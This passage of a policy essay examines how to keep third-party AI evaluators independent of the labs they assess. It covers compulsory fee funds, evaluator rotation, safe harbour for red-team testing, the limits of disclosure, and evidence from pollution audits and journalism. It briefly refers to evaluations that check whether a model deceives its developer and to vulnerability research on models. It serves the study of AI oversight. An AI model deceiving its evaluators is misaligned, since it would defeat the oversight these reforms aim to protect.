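Kalkar and colleagues propose that an auditor should be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. They also want a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes over access. Labs could still give outsiders more access than the law required, and if a lab later withdrew the extra access, those outsiders would keep the legal minimum.

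### Who pays and assigns the auditor?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same for AI if labs choose their evaluators. They want labs to pay compulsory fees into a common fund whose administrator chooses and pays the evaluator. Neither labs nor evaluators would help run the fund.

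Having someone other than the lab choose its reviewers addresses bargains, retaliation and the selection effect together, because a lab that dislikes a report can't deny its writer the next job. American drug companies already pay fees towards the regulator's review of their products without choosing the reviewer. Meta gave only partial independence to its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts the company has removed. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early, but the board needs more money from Meta to continue indefinitely.

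The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

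The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment alone. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence than anything available for voluntary codes.

Some evaluators have other business with the companies they assess. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients, and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to stop selling advice and repairs to labs. If such a rule covered parent companies, it would probably exclude Faculty from evaluating Anthropic, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, has a billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic.

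A central fund would make evaluators dependent on its administrator, who could come to favour the labs or the government of the day. This is the problem of regulatory capture, and Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators share friends, careers and ideas with lab staff. A more direct danger is that a government could pick its own auditors, as the Pentagon has picked its own reporters. Separating the people who license evaluators from those who assign them would help, as would publishing the reasons for each choice. These measures would add bureaucracy in a field where a model may be out of date within months.

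### Rotating evaluators

Rotation limits how long any one person depends on a source or grows fond of its staff. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors, in either direction. These would weaken an auditor's hope of a job at the lab. A similar hope may have affected some of the business journalists in Xu's study. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they are partly proposing rules for themselves.

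In the earlier illustration, an evaluator with no fixed term would risk losing access only for a report worth more than 27. With a three-year term, the threshold would be about 5 in the first year, 2.7 in the second, and zero in the last, when the evaluator has no future access to lose.

Rotating evaluators reduces dependence only if their employer doesn't want another contract. Even if METR replaced all six people inside Anthropic every year, METR would still need Anthropic. Rotation also loses knowledge, because a replacement may need weeks to learn how a lab's systems work. If the lab controls the timing, it can use rotation to remove its most persistent critic.

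### Protection for testing without approval

Labs' terms of use often forbid the probing that finds dangerous behaviour, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who do it risk losing access or facing legal threats. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked labs to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that followed the lab's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualified, so that the lab wouldn't be the only judge.

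Such a safe harbour blocks retaliation against people who use public models. It doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models or to information that only the lab holds. It may also help an attacker who claims to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice, which is sensible if someone other than the lab decides what counts as good practice.

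It is unclear whether any frontier lab has made both promises in full. The most visible programmes of 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Mythos programme, instead give approved applicants more freedom to test, but the labs still choose whom to approve. This arrangement may be reasonable for a model that can break into computer networks, but it offers little to a researcher who wants to test an ordinary chatbot and report deceptive answers.

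### Disclosure and its limits

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and the one evaluators have used most, as in METR's notes on independence. It is most useful when contract terms restrict what evaluators can report, because readers can see that evidence is missing. It doesn't restore that evidence, and it does little about bias that comes from liking a lab's staff or absorbing the lab's framing.

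Telling readers about a conflict of interest can even make things worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised made some allowance for the conflict, but too little, and their guesses were less accurate than those of people who weren't told.

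The advisers in the coin-jar experiment had no professional reputation at stake, and they earned money, not future access. An evaluator whose tests others can rerun has more reason to be careful. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest corrects for it.

More specific disclosures would help. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that show how far an auditor relied on the company's word. They also propose that conclusions expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Kalkar and colleagues want each report to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess, and they want an oversight body to receive the full report. If that body also received the draft written before the lab's review, it could check whether the lab's comments had corrected errors or softened criticism. It still couldn't see criticism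 the evaluator never wrote down.

### Work that needs no permission

Outsiders can also reduce their dependence by building substitutes before they need them. For reporters, these include documents, former employees and junior staff. So many government employees contacted Hannah Natanson of the *Washington Post* that she became known as the "federal government whisperer", according to CJR. Karen Hao similarly developed sources at OpenAI after its press office stopped speaking to her. For evaluators, substitutes include public and open-weight models, court records, and computing paid for by someone other than a lab.

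This blocks several mechanisms, because the source has nothing to withdraw and no text to approve. But it moves much of the risk to the people who talk. The FBI seized Natanson's devices in January 2026, and an employee who helps a reporter can lose a job or face prosecution. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protection for whistleblowers, which would make this work safer at AI labs.

Documents are also getting harder to obtain. Jason Leopold told CJR that US agencies have fewer staff to answer a growing number of records requests. A reporter in Mississippi said the state's health department now has lawyers go through files he could once simply read. AI labs are private companies, so freedom of information laws don't cover most of their records.

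Free credits are a poor substitute for independent resources. Adan and colleagues argue that wider access can let more people take part in evaluation but also make them more dependent, because the provider still controls the terms. A university that owned its computers could keep running the same tests on open-weight models after publishing a harsh report, but it would still need a lab's help to examine an unreleased model.
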